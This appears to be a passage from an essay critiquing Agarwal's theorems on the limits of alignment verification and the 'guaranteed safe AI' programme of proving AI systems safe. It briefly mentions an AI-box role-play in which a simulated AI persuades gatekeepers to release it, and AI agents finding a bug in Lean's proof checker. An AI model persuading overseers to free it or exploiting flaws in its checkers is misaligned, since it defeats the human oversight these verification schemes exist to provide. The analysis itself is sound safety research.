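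The first of Agarwal's two main theorems says that a method can't always be sound, complete and tractable at once. For feedforward networks, this follows from NP-completeness if P differs from NP, and for systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their memory and precision are limited.

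The second theorem is that a sound and tractable method can't be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. If no test falls in that range, we can't tell the two systems apart, so a sound method must reject both. With n tests, there is always some alignment cutoff, in place of 0.05, for which a sound method rejects a range of aligned thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

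This argument assumes that the checker can only observe outputs. But a checker that can read the program can compare θ with 0.05, and the paper's definitions allow this because they give the checker the system as its input. Agarwal also argues that the second barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, but in that case a checker could read a feedforward network's weights and decide the NP-complete question quickly. The keeper's proof is another counterexample to the idea that finitely many steps can't establish anything about infinitely many inputs.

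The theorem applies to outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its replies. Someone who runs a simulation has its program, so the theorem doesn't limit what they can prove about it.

Agarwal supports the argument with an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. Interval analysis could certify that the network obeyed a rule on 49% of a square region, but not on the whole region. This failure shows a weakness of interval analysis rather than a general limit. Each ReLU switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a checker could examine every piece exactly. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so it may break the rule somewhere, in which case a sound checker should not certify it.

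### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed that developers of powerful AI should prove that their systems are safe. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof could put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

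Undecidability is not a good objection to this programme. Solving the harming problem would require a checker that gives a definite answer about every program, whereas here the developer only has to supply a proof for one system and can redesign the system if they can't find one. The effort of writing proofs is also a weaker objection now that AI systems can write millions of lines of them.

People could also let a very capable AI write the proof without trusting the AI, because a proof checker would test the proof. Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded some human gatekeepers to release him, but persuasion has no effect on a proof checker. The AI might still find a bug in the checker, as AI agents did in Lean's.

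A more serious objection is that the model or the specification may be wrong. The keeper's proof assumes at most 2 metres of rain a day. If 3 metres fall when the water is 7 metres deep, the valley floods, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification could also leave out something important. A keeper who emptied the reservoir for good would never cause a flood, but the people in the valley would have no water.

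De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) raised this problem in their critique of program verification. They quote the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked about a precise definition that was supposed to match a vague intuition, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" No proof checker can answer this, because the intuition is not a formal statement.

In one of the competition's benchmarks, for example, networks have to recognise certain sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Another program first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tools then try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains the lists for many rewordings of the same sentence. Even if they succeed, a new rewording could fall outside the box. Agarwal argues more generally that it is harder to make sure a verified region covers the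 inputs a system will actually receive than to verify the region.

This objection seems right for powerful AI acting in the real world. The proof that the harming problem is undecidable needs only one act that everyone agrees is harmful, but a guarantee that an AI will never do harm needs a definition that covers every harmful act, and nobody has written one. Proofs have succeeded where the requirements are much narrower, as with Signal's cryptography. Narrow guarantees can still be valuable. One example is a proof that everything an AI sends must pass through an output filter, though it wouldn't show that the filter's standards are good.

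A closed simulation avoids half of the problem because its program describes its world exactly, so nobody has to guess how much rain might fall. The specification can also be easy to state formally. For "the lever never moves", the programmer who built the clerk's room knows which part of the memory stores the lever's position. "Nobody in the valley ever suffers" is harder to state, because we would first have to define which patterns in the simulation's memory are people and which of their states are suffering.
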